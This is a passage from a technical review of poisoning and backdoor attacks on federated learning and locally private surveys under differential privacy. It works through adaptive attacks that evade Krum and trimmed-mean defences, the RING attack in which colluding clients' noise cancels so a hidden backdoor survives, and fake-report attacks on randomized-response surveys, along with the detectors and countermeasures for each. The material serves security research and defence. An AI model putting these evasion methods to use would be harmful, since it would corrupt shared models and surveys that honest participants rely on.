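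The 2025 paper keeps the same reinforcement-learning defence and reward, but says designers can choose ε before training begins instead of changing it from round to round. The evaluation again measures whether the rewards and the agent's estimates settle down. The estimates settled in most settings, but not with the discount factor of 1 which the 2021 paper used, and which gives future rewards the same weight as immediate ones.

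Hossain and colleagues also combine the agent with Krum, a rule that keeps only the update most similar to the others. When 2 of 30 clients are malicious, Krum narrows the gap between the loss with and without an attack, but raises both losses because it discards useful updates. Without Krum, the agent identifies two good values of ε, about 0.98 for more privacy and about 1.31 for lower loss, and the designer still has to choose between them. The losses at each ε come from experiments run in advance, so the designer could find the same values by calculating the reward for each ε and picking the highest.

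### Does privacy noise stop a server from detecting poisoning?

*Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* (2025) tests cruder attacks. Malicious clients either change the labels on their training data or reverse the signs of the model's parameters before sending them. The simulation has ten clients, up to three of them malicious, and values of ε from 0.1 to 10. It uses MNIST and two network-traffic datasets for recognising cyberattacks, one of them from internet-connected devices.

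The main detector tests each new global model on a secret dataset and raises an alarm if the error rate rises too far. Over 100 complete training runs, it was right about 97% of the time on MNIST, 98% on ordinary network traffic and 88% on the device data. If the server has no test data, clients can test the model and report the error rates. In one example, this detected the attack one round later, after the server had sent out the poisoned model.

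A second method measures how far each client's update is from the average, splits the distances into two groups, and assumes that the smaller group comes from malicious clients. The paper argues that privacy noise hardly affects this method in a large network. It divides each distance by the number of parameters, M, and shows that the mean squared contribution of the noise is then about σ²/M, which shrinks as the network grows.

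But the attack's contribution is also divided by M, so this doesn't show that detection gets easier. That depends on how the attack grows with the network. If it moves every parameter by a fixed fraction of the noise, as DeSMP does, it becomes easier to detect in a larger network, as the dγ calculation shows. If the total length of the false update stays fixed, the attack becomes harder to detect because the noise grows with the network.

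The experiments also show that more noise can make attacked training harder to distinguish from honest training. As ε falls from 10 to 0.1, the difference in error rate between the two shrinks by 33% on the ordinary traffic and 41% on the device data. The gap in distance used to identify malicious clients shrinks by 48% and 81% at ε = 0.1. The paper concludes that detection still works under strong privacy, but the 100 runs that measured how accurately the method identifies malicious clients used as little noise as possible. When only 5% of one client's data were false, the method barely identified that client.

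These attackers do not try to imitate the noise, so the results do not rule out a stealthier attack. They do show that a defender can detect an attack by checking the model's performance, without knowing anything about the noise. The same check would apply to DeSMP. A shift small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged might go undetected, but it would also do little damage.

Le and colleagues designed a detector to work on noisy updates. It maps each update to a point in two dimensions, groups points that lie close together, and rejects the rest. The noise spreads the points out but changes the density of each region only slightly. Their system also lets clients replace an unhelpful new update with the previous round's. They report 35% less privacy noise and accuracy similar to that of a model without malicious clients.

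### When clients skip the noise altogether

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses of accuracy in an evaluation of three training methods under LDP. Two of the methods, LDPSGD and PrivateFL, add Gaussian noise during each client's training. The third, LDP-FL, replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true value.

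The simplest attack trains the local model to make more mistakes instead of fewer. A stronger one works backwards from a bad global model that the attacker wants. If the attacker controls 2 of 20 clients, both send

10 × (desired model) − 9 × (estimated honest model).

When the server averages these with the 18 honest models, it gets the model the attackers want if the estimate is right. Attackers can put their false values through the privacy mechanism or skip it.

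The table shows the error rates with 2 of 20 clients malicious and no defence. All the tasks have ten classes, so random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

| Method and images | No attack | Random updates | Reversed training, with noise | Desired model, with noise | Desired model, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, digits | 5% | 31% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| LDPSGD, clothing | 22% | 40% | 56% | 90% | 90% |
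| LDPSGD, colour photographs (larger network) | 37% | 54% | 61% | 90% | 90% |
| LDP-FL, digits | 11% | 56% | 64% | 89% | 87% |

The strongest attack exaggerates the update tenfold, which reduces the classifier to guessing even when the attackers add no privacy noise. The LDPSGD tests also use weak privacy, with ε at 13 for digits and clothing and 85 for photographs.

In LDP-FL, the privacy mechanism gives attackers more influence. If honest parameters lie within a distance r of a central value c, the two permitted values are c ± r·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, they are 2.2r from the centre, and at ε = 0.1 they are 20r away. Honest clients choose between them at random, so their noise largely cancels when the server averages the values, but an attacker can always choose the more harmful one. When ε is small, halving it almost exactly doubles how far from the centre an attacker's value can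 be, as in the attack on a single total.

Wang and colleagues then add two defences. Multi-Krum averages the updates that are most similar to one another, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. Under Multi-Krum, with 3 of 20 clients malicious, the unmodified attacks on the clothing images raise the LDPSGD error rate from 22% to at most 31%, because most are so extreme that the server ignores them. The trimmed mean is less effective, especially for PrivateFL, where the error rate reaches 56%.

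An adaptive version of the attack gets past both defences more often. Against Multi-Krum, the attackers find the point with the smallest total distance to all the honest updates, then move from it in a harmful direction until they are as far away as the nearest honest update. The error rate for LDPSGD and PrivateFL exceeds 60% when 15% of clients are malicious, and approaches 80% when 20% are. Against the trimmed mean, the attackers keep each parameter within the range of values that the server would accept from honest clients. With 15% of clients malicious, the error rate reaches 90% on digits and exceeds 50% on clothing.

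This attack hides in the privacy noise. Noise with a standard deviation of σ on each of d parameters places a typical honest update about σ√d from the centre, so the attackers can shift their updates about that far too. A DeSMP shift with γ = 0.5 has the same total length, but it moves every parameter upwards instead of in the most harmful direction. More noise lets the attackers make a larger shift. At ε = 0.75, the attack is highly effective against LDPSGD or PrivateFL with only 5% to 10% of clients malicious, even with these defences.

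The attackers need a lot of information, because Wang and colleagues assume that they can intercept every honest update. The malicious clients can all send the same update, which makes Multi-Krum more likely to accept them but also makes them easy to detect. Updates from two honest clients with independent noise would be about σ√(2d) apart and practically never identical, so a server could reject duplicates. The attackers would then have to add noise of their own, which would use up some of the distance they need for the attack.

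## Colluding clients whose noise cancels out

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. A backdoor attacker wants the model's accuracy to stay high so that nobody looks for a problem, whereas some other attackers want to make the model useless. Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy hinders backdoor attacks or helps them.

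### Privacy noise as a defence

DP limits how much one record can change a trained model, so it should also limit the harm from one false record. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that models trained with DP resist an attacker who can alter only a few records, but that this protection weakens as the attacker alters more. With k false records, the factor e^ε in the guarantee becomes e^(kε), as it does for a private total.

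*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested this protection against backdoors. In one experiment, 2,400 clients trained a model to read handwritten digits. About 24 took part in each round, including one malicious client. The attacker turned one corner pixel white in their own images and labelled them all 0. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after 300 rounds.

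| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clip each update to length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clip to length 5, add a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clip to length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Every client adds DP noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| The server adds DP noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP defends against backdoors better than the earlier methods and call the loss of accuracy limited, but a fall from 92% to 62% is large for a digit classifier. Clipping to length 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as server noise did, with little loss of accuracy, although clipping alone provides no privacy.

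Clipping also explains much of the benefit in a study of centralised training. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, consider a trusted trainer who gathers data from strangers, clips the influence of each example and adds noise during training. The model fits rare examples badly because it can't memorise them, so the trainer can find them by their high losses. When 5% of the images in a set of digits were letters, noise raised a detection score from 84 to 97 out of 100. On logs from a large file system, one noise setting reduced missed anomalies from 619 to 383 and false alarms from 833 to 762.

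In their backdoor test, 1% of the training images were poisoned, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time without a defence. Clipping without noise cut the success rate to 0.35% and raised the detection score for poisoned images from 27 to 92. Adding noise brought the score to 95 at best, and the noise was far too small to give meaningful privacy.

Du and colleagues support their results with a theorem on the gap in loss between outliers and normal data, but the theorem doesn't explain those results. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, it guarantees a gap only if ε is below about 0.0015, and their experiments used much less noise than such a small ε requires.

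Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested noise and clipping separately. They trained a simple classifier to tell 3s from 5s using a DP method that adds noise without clipping, and attacked one test image at a time by inserting five mislabelled copies of it into the training data. On their scale, 0 means the defence removes the harm and 1 means it makes no difference. The median score was 9 at ε = 2 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so the private models did much worse than an undefended one. These scores include errors that the noise causes by itself, so a score of 27 doesn't mean the poison became 27 times as effective. Clipping without noise beat the undefended model in up to 60% of cases. Oprea and Jagielski argue that DP itself is not a defence, and that clipping probably explains DP's earlier successes.

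### Adding the noise or skipping it

In all these tests, someone other than the attacker ensures that the noise is added. Under local differential privacy, a client who controls their own device can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. Backdoor success fell from 97% to 35% when every client added noise, but when only the honest clients did, the backdoor worked better than it had without differential privacy.

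A server might still catch the attackers who skip the noise. Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether six published defences could do this in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026, accepted for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). Krum, Flame, FreqFed and MESAS compare the updates with one another, DeepSight examines how the updated models behave, and FLShield lets other clients test the models and vote.

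The baseline experiment used MNIST digits and ε = 1. Each round involved 30 clients, including six malicious ones that added a white square to half of their images. Without a defence, attackers who skipped the noise succeeded almost every time, but DeepSight and Flame removed most of their updates. Attackers who added honest noise had a weaker backdoor, but the defences could hardly distinguish their updates from those of other clients. Several defences discarded honest and malicious updates alike, which reduced accuracy without weakening the backdoor much further.

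Krum, which favours updates that are similar to one another, made matters worse when attackers skipped the noise. When noise dominates, the squared distance between a noiseless update and an honest one is about half that between two honest updates, so the noiseless update looks more typical than the honest ones. In a later test at ε = 1, with data spread unevenly among clients, Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates and 42% of the honest ones.

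### Noise that sums to zero

Li and colleagues then designed RING, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate their noise. Each adds random noise to a poisoned update, and the group chooses the noise so that it sums to zero. The noise disguises each update as an honest one, but it cancels when the server adds up the updates, leaving the backdoor at full strength. The idea comes from secret sharing in cryptography, in which each share looks random but the shares together reveal a secret.

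For a group of m colluders, the noise on each update is normally distributed with variance

σ² · (m − 1)/m

on each parameter, where σ² is the variance of honest noise. With two colluders, it is half the honest variance. With six, it is 83%.

The main evaluation uses one set of digit images, two sets of colour photographs and one set of tweets, with the data split unevenly among the clients in three ways. In each round, 20% of the clients are malicious. The privacy loss ε is 5 for the digits and tweets and 20 for the photographs. Averaged over the six defences, RING made the model give the attacker's answer for 90.3% of inputs with the trigger, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added honest noise and 51.9% for those who added none.

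The table gives the success rates on MNIST with uneven data.

| Defence | Honest noise, ε = 1 | No noise, ε = 1 | RING, ε = 1 | RING, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 84% | 13% | 99% | 100% |
| Krum | 42% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Flame | 65% | 13% | 100% | 11% |
| MESAS | 71% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| FreqFed | 61% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| FLShield | 91% | 48% | 99% | 100% |

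At ε = 10, the noise no longer hides the colluders from Krum, Flame or FreqFed. At ε = 0.5, RING still succeeds at least 90% of the time on MNIST in the four settings tested, but with that much noise the model classifies only 11% to 22% of ordinary digits correctly. The attack is therefore most dangerous between these two values, where the noise is large enough to hide an update but small enough to leave a usable model.

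RING does little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs. With no defence and ε = 5, the digit classifier was 92% accurate under RING, compared with 89% and 91% under the two simpler attacks. RING's damage comes from the false data hidden in the noise, whereas some other attacks on federated learning lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Some of the models were poor to begin with. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy was only about 27% in one test and 36% in another. Both tests set ε to 20, which offers little formal protection because it allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of 485 million. On the tweets, accuracy was around 60% for a choice between two answers. Both simpler attacks succeeded there more than 98% of the time against every defence except Flame, so RING had little room to improve on them.

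RING also can't make a weak backdoor strong. Li and colleagues combined it with a distributed backdoor, in which each client plants only part of the trigger. With no defence, the combined attack succeeded 33% of the time on MNIST, compared with 25% for attackers who added no noise.

### Normal alone, conspicuous together

RING's weakness is that cancellation makes the colluding clients' noise negatively correlated. If the group's noise has to sum to zero, low values from some members must offset a high value from another. In a group of m clients, the correlation between any two is −1/(m − 1), which is −0.2 for a group of six. In a group of two, it is −1, so each client's noise is the negative of the other's. Li and colleagues concede that updates which look normal separately may not look normal together.

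They report that Flame and MESAS exploit this when there are only two colluders. On MNIST, MESAS kept 5% of the pair's updates, and the backdoor worked 4% of the time. With four colluders, it worked 93% of the time. On the tweets, the attack's success rate against Flame rose from 25% with two colluders to 95% with four.

Mirror-image noise can't be the whole explanation, though. On the tweets, Flame kept only 1% of the updates from two attackers who added honest, independent noise, and MESAS kept 7%. Two unusual clients may be easier for these defences to isolate than four.

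A defender could look for the correlation directly. Multiply two clients' updates parameter by parameter and add up the products. For independent noise on d parameters, the sum is close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ²√d. For two members of a RING group, it averages −dσ²/m, which is

√d/m standard deviations

below zero. With 10,000 parameters and six colluders, that is about 17 standard deviations. A round of 30 clients has only 435 pairs to check, so an alarm at six standard deviations would almost never go off by chance.

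In a small model, the genuine updates could obscure this result, because colluders who train the same backdoor produce similar updates. This matters less in a large model. The network for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million parameters, and each client has about 400 images. At the experiment's noise level, a client's genuine update from one step makes up less than 0.1% of the squared length of the noisy update. With six colluders, the correlation between two of their noisy updates would be more than 500 standard deviations below zero.

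With 11 million parameters, even a test on single updates could work. In a group of six, the squared length of each colluder's noise is about 17% too small, although Li and colleagues call the difference in variance subtle. The squared length of honest noise is within 0.13% of its expected value 99.7% of the time. As with the dγ calculation for shifted noise, a small difference in each parameter becomes obvious across the whole update.

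*Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already described a server that makes this check. The server rejects an update if its squared length is more than three standard deviations from the value expected for DP noise, or if its parameters don't follow the expected normal distribution. Clients train on small batches, usually of 8 or 16 examples, so that noise dominates every honest update. The server then compares the direction of each remaining update with one computed from its own small set of labelled data.

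In their experiments, this system withstood attacks on accuracy with up to 90% of clients malicious. They leave backdoors to future work, and Li and colleagues did not include the system among their six defences. The length check alone might soon fail, because colluders who knew about it could use slightly more noise. Using more noise would not remove the negative correlation, which any noise that cancels must have.

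With six colluders, the KL divergence of one colluder's noise from honest noise is only about 0.008 per parameter. For the group's joint noise, the divergence is infinite, because independent noise has zero probability of cancelling exactly. A stealth budget for each client therefore does not limit how suspicious the group can look.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Li and colleagues consider several other ways to stop RING and find a cost in each:

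- **More visible colluders.** Raising ε reduces the honest noise, which makes the malicious updates easier to detect. It also weakens everyone's privacy.
- **Dropping updates at random.** If some colluders' updates are missing, the noise no longer cancels completely. But if the server keeps half of the updates and there are four colluders, the variance of the noise left in their average is still only about 38% of what it would be with honest noise. In a test on MNIST, dropping updates reduced accuracy more noticeably than it reduced the backdoor's success.
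- **A strict deadline.** Colluders need time to coordinate. In one example, an honest client takes about 5.9 seconds and a colluder about 6.7, so a limit of 6 seconds would separate them. This leaves honest clients less than a tenth of a second to spare. On real networks, the deadline would exclude people with slow devices and bias the model towards those with fast ones. It also assumes that the colluders have to communicate during each round.
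- **Noise added by the server.** Since the server adds this noise after the updates are combined, the colluders can't cancel it. Strong server noise cut the backdoor's success on MNIST from 99.9% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing. It also does nothing to protect clients from a server that wants to read their updates.

Server noise degrades honest clients' updates a second time, because the clients have already added their own noise. Naseri and colleagues got a much better result from server noise when the clients added none, with 6% backdoor success and 78% accuracy. That setup would also leave no client noise for RING to imitate, but clients would have to trust the server with their unprotected updates, which local noise is meant to avoid.

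Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, would protect clients from the server but disable every defence that inspects updates one by one. The server could still detect missing noise from the sum. If the noise of six out of 30 clients cancels, the variance of the total noise is 20% too low, which would be easy to measure in a large model. The server would then know not to use that round, but not which clients colluded.

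The attack also requires at least two colluders in the same round. In most of the experiments, the server chose clients in a fixed order. Li and colleagues also tested random selection, where a malicious client added honest noise if it was the only malicious client in the round. With 20% of all clients malicious, success stayed above 97% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 5%, only half of the rounds included two or more malicious clients, and success on MNIST ranged from 21% to 72%. An attacker would therefore need to control a substantial share of the clients, which is harder in a network of millions of phones than in a group of hospitals.

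### Who controls the noise

These studies appear to contradict each other largely because their attackers control different parts of the process. In Ma et al. and Du et al., the attacker supplies false data, but an honest trainer applies the privacy mechanism, so clipping and noise limit each false record's effect. In the most successful test by Naseri et al., the server applies the clipping and noise. With RING, the attackers choose their own noise, so the DP guarantee doesn't limit their influence, though it still protects the honest clients' data.

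Even when attackers add honest noise, the guarantee covers only a small number of records. Each malicious client in the RING experiments poisoned half of its data, or about 250 images on MNIST. At ε = 5, the factor e^(kε), where k is the number of poisoned records, is then too large to set a practical limit. This fits the result for honest noise at that setting, where the MNIST backdoor worked 97% of the time without a defence.

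For local noise to be a reliable defence, the server would need proof that each client drew it at random. Checking that an update looks noisy isn't enough, because RING's updates pass that check under most of the six defences.

RING is designed to attack defences that stay fixed. The colluders balance looking like honest clients against keeping the backdoor strong, without knowing which defence the server uses. Li and colleagues don't model the server's response or compute an equilibrium. If the server started checking pairs of clients for negative correlation, the colluders would have to form larger groups or let some of the noise remain, which would weaken the backdoor. Nobody has worked out how much damage they could still do against a server that expected this.

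## Private surveys: trimming suspicious reports as a repeated game

Local noise also protects surveys, where each person sends one noisy answer and the collector only has to count the answers. Google and Apple have both deployed such systems. The oldest method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965.

Suppose the question is whether someone has a certain illness. Each device reports the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). The ratio p/q is e^ε, so this satisfies ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1, 73% of reports are true, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5% are.

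If a share π of people have the illness, the expected share of yes reports is s = πp + (1 − π)q. Solving for π gives the correction formula:

estimate of π = (s − q)/(p − q).

At ε = 1, about 27% of reports are yes even when nobody surveyed is ill, and the formula corrects that figure to zero.

### Why a fake answer counts for more

The correction has to magnify a weak signal, so it also magnifies each report. A yes adds (1 − q)/(p − q) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1) people to the estimated number who are ill, and a no subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, a yes counts as 1.58 people and a no as −0.58. At ε = 0.1, they count as 10.5 and −9.5. An honest person's report averages out to 1 if they are ill and 0 if they aren't, because the device sometimes sends the wrong answer. A fake user who skips the randomisation and always answers yes adds the full 1.58 or 10.5 people with each report.

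Now suppose nobody is ill, but a share f of users are fake and always answer yes. The share of yes reports is (1 − f)q + f, and the correction gives

estimate = f(1 − q)/(p − q) = f · e^ε/(e^ε − 1).

With 5% fake users, the estimate is 7.9% at ε = 1 and 53% at ε = 0.1. A larger survey doesn't reduce the attack's effect. At ε = 0.1, the noise in honest users' reports gives the estimate a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with 10,000 people and 1 point with a million, but the attack adds 53 points in both cases.

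*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) compares this with a milder attack, in which fake users lie about their answer but randomise it honestly. Each fake user counts as one person on average, so if 5% of users are fake, they add 5 points at any ε. The reasoning that limits detection of one false record also applies here, so the collector can hardly identify such a user from a single report.

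The stronger attack can be just as hard to see in the total. At ε = 0.1, the fake users raise the share of yes reports from 47.5% to 50.1%, the same share an honest survey would produce if 53% of people were ill. Cheu and colleagues prove that some version of this problem affects every local protocol in which users send messages without back-and-forth. If m of n users are fake, they can add an error of roughly m/(εn) in any such protocol.

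With d possible answers, the error can grow to about m√d/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor, so the results can become useless if a fraction of about ε/√d of the users is malicious. In a survey of which word people type, with a 10,000-word dictionary and ε = 1, that is around 1% of users.

### The trimming game

Unlike a yes-or-no survey, a survey that collects numbers has outliers, so the collector can trim the data by discarding the most extreme reports. An attacker who knows a fixed trimming threshold can stay just inside it, as with BDD. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models the contest as a game that repeats every time the collector gathers new data.

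The game has two players, a collector and an attacker who coordinates all the fake users. In each round, the collector chooses a trimming point and the attacker chooses where to place the false values. The collector judges the quality of each round's data before setting the next trimming point. The attacker knows the collector's standard for judging quality and the previous round's trimming point, and can read a public board that shows the data the collector kept.

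The attacker's payoff is P, the damage from false values that survive trimming. The collector loses both P and T, the accuracy lost when trimming removes honest values. Both players choose a value from a range that starts where P equals T, since trimming below that point would hurt the collector more than it helps. The range ends at the largest value the collector expects the attacker to try.

Fu and colleagues reduce each player's options to "soft" and "hard". A soft collector trims only the most extreme values, and a hard one trims many more. A soft attacker sends moderate false values, and a hard one sends large ones. This example sets the damage at 2 or 10 and the trimming loss at 1 or 6. The table lists the collector's payoff first.

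| | Soft attacker | Hard attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Soft collector | −3, 2 | −11, 10 |
| Hard collector | −6, 0 | −6, 0 |

(The paper's own table has the wrong signs for a soft collector facing a hard attacker.)

In a single round, an attacker facing a soft collector would attack hard, so the collector trims hard and loses 6. Fu and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma and say that both sides playing hard is the only equilibrium. If the players can randomise, there are other equilibria, because an attacker who faces hard trimming gets nothing whether it plays soft or hard. In this example, a hard collector is in equilibrium with any attacker who plays hard at least three-eighths of the time, and the payoffs are the same in all these equilibria.

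The collector and the attacker would both do better if both were soft. They can't reach that outcome in one round, but a collector who will meet the attacker again can offer soft trimming and threaten to end it.

### When the threat works

Suppose the attacker values each round 90% as much as the one before. A soft attacker who never provokes the collector earns 2 per round, for a total value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A hard attacker earns 10 per round until the collector notices, and nothing afterwards. If each round of a hard attack goes unnoticed with probability u, the attack is worth 10/(1 − 0.9u). The attacker therefore stays soft only if u is below 0.56, so the collector has to notice at least 44% of hard attacks in the round they occur.

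Theorem 3 of the paper gives the general condition. With a discount rate d, the attacker complies if

(gain per round from complying)/(gain per round from defecting) > (1 − d)/(1 − du).

Fu and colleagues assume the two players are symmetric and use an average of their gains in this formula, although the attacker's decision depends only on the attacker's own gains.

The threat also works only if the game has no known end. If both sides knew which round was last, the attacker would play hard in that round, the collector would expect it, and cooperation would then fail in each earlier round, back to the first.

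Fu and colleagues describe the long-run outcome using the principle of least action from physics, which determines the path a moving object takes. They replace the object's position with each player's accumulated payoff, and time with the number of rounds. In what they call the Stackelberg equilibrium, each player's accumulated payoff then grows at a constant rate. But they assume the principle rather than deriving it from the players' incentives. Many strategies are also compatible with a constant rate, so the result doesn't rule out that a player would want to change theirs.

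### Tit-for-tat and Elastic

The paper tests two trimming strategies around a reference percentile, such as the 90th:

- **Tit-for-tat** starts by discarding everything above the 91st percentile. If the data quality fails the test, it moves to the 87th percentile and stays there. Ordinary tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move and so forgives an opponent who returns to cooperation. This version never forgives.
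- **Elastic** adjusts the threshold a little in every round in response to the attacker's last position. A parameter k, either 0.1 or 0.5, sets the strength of the response.

Elastic is meant for noisy data, where an honest round can fail the quality test by chance. If that happens in 5% of honest rounds, the unforgiving strategy has a 64% chance of ending cooperation within 20 rounds even if the attacker never defects.

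Fu and colleagues argue that under Elastic the two payoffs oscillate like weights joined by a spring. Their equation has a plus sign where a spring's equation has a minus, which makes the gap between the players grow exponentially. Under the rules they use in the experiments, the players settle at fixed positions instead of oscillating or moving apart exponentially. With a reference percentile of 90 and k = 0.5, the collector's threshold settles near the 87.3rd percentile and the attacker near the 85.7th.

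This resting point isn't an equilibrium either. The printed rule raises the threshold when the attacker moves up, which rewards the attacker instead of penalising them. An attacker who ignored their assigned rule and stayed just below the 89th percentile would also escape trimming, and would do more damage if larger values are more harmful.

### Results with and without trimming

The experiments use three standard machine-learning datasets (Control, with 600 records; Vehicle, with 752; and Letter, with 20,000), 284,807 credit card records and about a million New York taxi pick-up times. Fu and colleagues run each clustering test for 20 rounds and average the results over 100 repetitions. When at most 1% of values are false, accepting everything gives the best clusters, because trimming removes more good data than bad. When 20% to 50% are false, the new strategies beat fixed thresholds in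 almost every case, and Elastic with k = 0.5 does best.

The clearest figures come from a classifier trained on Control with an attack ratio of 0.4.

| Defence | Classification error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3.2% |
| Attack, no trimming | 4.5% |
| Fixed threshold, attacker spread over the top 10% | 4.9% |
| Fixed threshold, attacker just inside | 5.1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.9% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 | 4.4% |
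| Elastic, k = 0.5 | 4.3% |

A fixed threshold is worse than no defence here. Tit-for-tat beats no trimming by 0.6 percentage points, or fewer than four records if the test covers all 600. The paper also assumes in the clustering tests that tit-for-tat never ends cooperation by mistake, which removes the strategy's main weakness.

In another test on Control, with an attack ratio of 0.2, the attacker places false values at either the 99th or the 90th percentile. Fu and colleagues treat the attacker who always chooses the 99th as playing the equilibrium strategy, and conclude that this attacker gains more. However, their table shows that fewer of this attacker's false values survive. Under Elastic, false values make up 14% of the remaining data if the attacker always uses the 99th percentile and 23% if they always use the 90th. The conclusion could still hold if each surviving extreme value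 did much more damage, but the table doesn't measure damage. If 20% of the records were false and the collector discarded 12% of all records, all of them honest, false values would also make up 23% of the remaining data.

The paper also reports that Elastic's cost per round falls from 0.6–0.8% over five rounds to less than 0.1% over 50. Multiplying each figure by its number of rounds gives nearly the same total, so the drop comes from spreading that total over more rounds.

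In the taxi test, the only one that uses LDP, trimming has a lower mean squared error at every setting than the Expectation-Maximization Filter, an earlier method that estimates the attackers' distribution and removes its effect. The fake users facing that filter lie about their data but randomise it honestly, so they don't exploit the amplification. The results change noticeably below about ε = 1.5, where the noise makes trimming remove more honest reports.

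Suppose everyone's true value is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each device adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, which has a scale of 2. If 5% of users are fake and each report 7.8, the 99th percentile of honest reports, the average is 0.39 too high. If the collector discards everything above 3.2, the honest 90th percentile, and the fake users report just below that cutoff, the average is 0.37 too low. Without any attack, the same trimming would make the average 0.58 too low. Halving ε doubles all these errors. Trimming both ends equally would remove the bias from trimming in this symmetrical example, but not when the true values are skewed.

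### What repetition adds

In the one-shot equilibrium of 2020, the defender's detector limits the damage whatever the attacker does within the score limit, and neither side has to consider the future. In a zero-sum game, the two sides have nothing to bargain over, however many rounds they play. They can bargain in the trimming game only because trimming also destroys honest data, a loss the attacker doesn't share. The payoffs that Fu and colleagues give for trimming therefore make the game non-zero-sum, although they call it zero-sum.

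The bargain also requires more information than the 2020 defence, whose defender needs to know the clean distribution f0. The trimming collector needs a quality test that can recognise a hard attack within a round or so, and a reference round free of false data. Privacy noise makes the test less reliable, which raises u, the chance that defection goes unnoticed. A collector could reduce u by making each round larger or adding up evidence across rounds, as DP-BDD does, but this would delay the punishment.

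In a survey, punishment by hard trimming also affects every honest user. The threat of it doesn't deter an attacker who only wants to spoil one round, because that attacker has no future gains to lose.

*Game of Coding* (2024), a paper on decentralised machine learning, describes a game with a collector that doesn't need this kind of bargain. The collector commits first, and the attacker can then answer with any noise distribution. The attacker's payoff rises with both the error and the chance that the collector accepts the data, so the attacker limits the damage only to get the data accepted, not for fear of a later round.

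### Detecting fake reports without a game

Many surveys ask people to choose from a long list, such as their favourite emoji. In generalised randomised response (GRR), each device reports one item, usually a random one. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, it reports the true item 0.27% of the time, so one fake report counts as about 596 people. In optimal unary encoding (OUE), the device sends one noisy bit for every item. A fake report adds only 3.2 people to the count of each item it supports, but it can support many items at once.

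*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defends surveys like these without modelling a game. It starts from the maximal gain attack, in which the attacker sets the bits for all the target items to 1 and then adds random items until the report has as many 1s as an honest report has on average.

Matching that average makes the fake reports detectable. With OUE, 1,024 items and ε = 1, honest reports contain about 276 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Only 2.8% of them contain exactly 275, whereas every fake report does. If 5% of a million users are fake, about 77,000 reports would have 275 ones, compared with 28,000 in an honest survey. The detector, Diffstats, looks for such excesses and then for items that the suspicious reports have in common.

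Li and colleagues measure how well Diffstats detects fake users by its F1 score, which is 1 if it flags every fake user and nobody else. Diffstats scored about 0.8 in most tests, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. They then designed an adaptive attack in which the number of 1s in fake reports follows the same distribution as in honest ones. Diffstats scored zero against this attack when anywhere from 1% to 10% of users were fake.

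The fallback detects that an attack has happened without identifying the fake users. It adds up the corrected counts that are too large to be noise and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds the number of users. Leaving out the small counts is essential in GRR because the corrected counts of all the items always add up to the number of users, whether or not there is an attack.

The table shows how often this test was right against the adaptive attack at ε = 0.5. OLH and HST, two other survey methods, shorten each answer with a hash function before adding noise.

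| Data | OUE, 1% fake | OLH, 1% fake | HST, 1% fake | All three, 5% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1,000,000 users | 98% | 88% | 53% | 100% |
| Emoji, 218,477 users | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fire department calls, 723,090 users | 50% | 65% | 53% | 100% |

Half of the 40 trials in each cell had no attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%. The test is therefore reliable when 5% of users are fake but often useless when 1% are. The attackers in these trials adapted to Diffstats but not to the fallback. An attacker who knew about the fallback could promote the targets less strongly to keep the sum below the limit.

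### Repairing the estimates

A collector who detects an attack but can't repeat the survey can try to repair the results. Most methods rely on true shares never being negative and always adding up to 100%. Norm-Sub, for example, subtracts the same amount from every estimate and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 100%.

Suppose a survey uses OUE at ε = 1, and 5% of users promote ten items that almost nobody chose. The other items follow the steep distribution of the synthetic data, where the three most popular have shares of 39%, 14% and 7.5%. If we ignore random noise, the results are roughly as follows.

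| | Truth | Attack, no repair | Attack, Norm-Sub |
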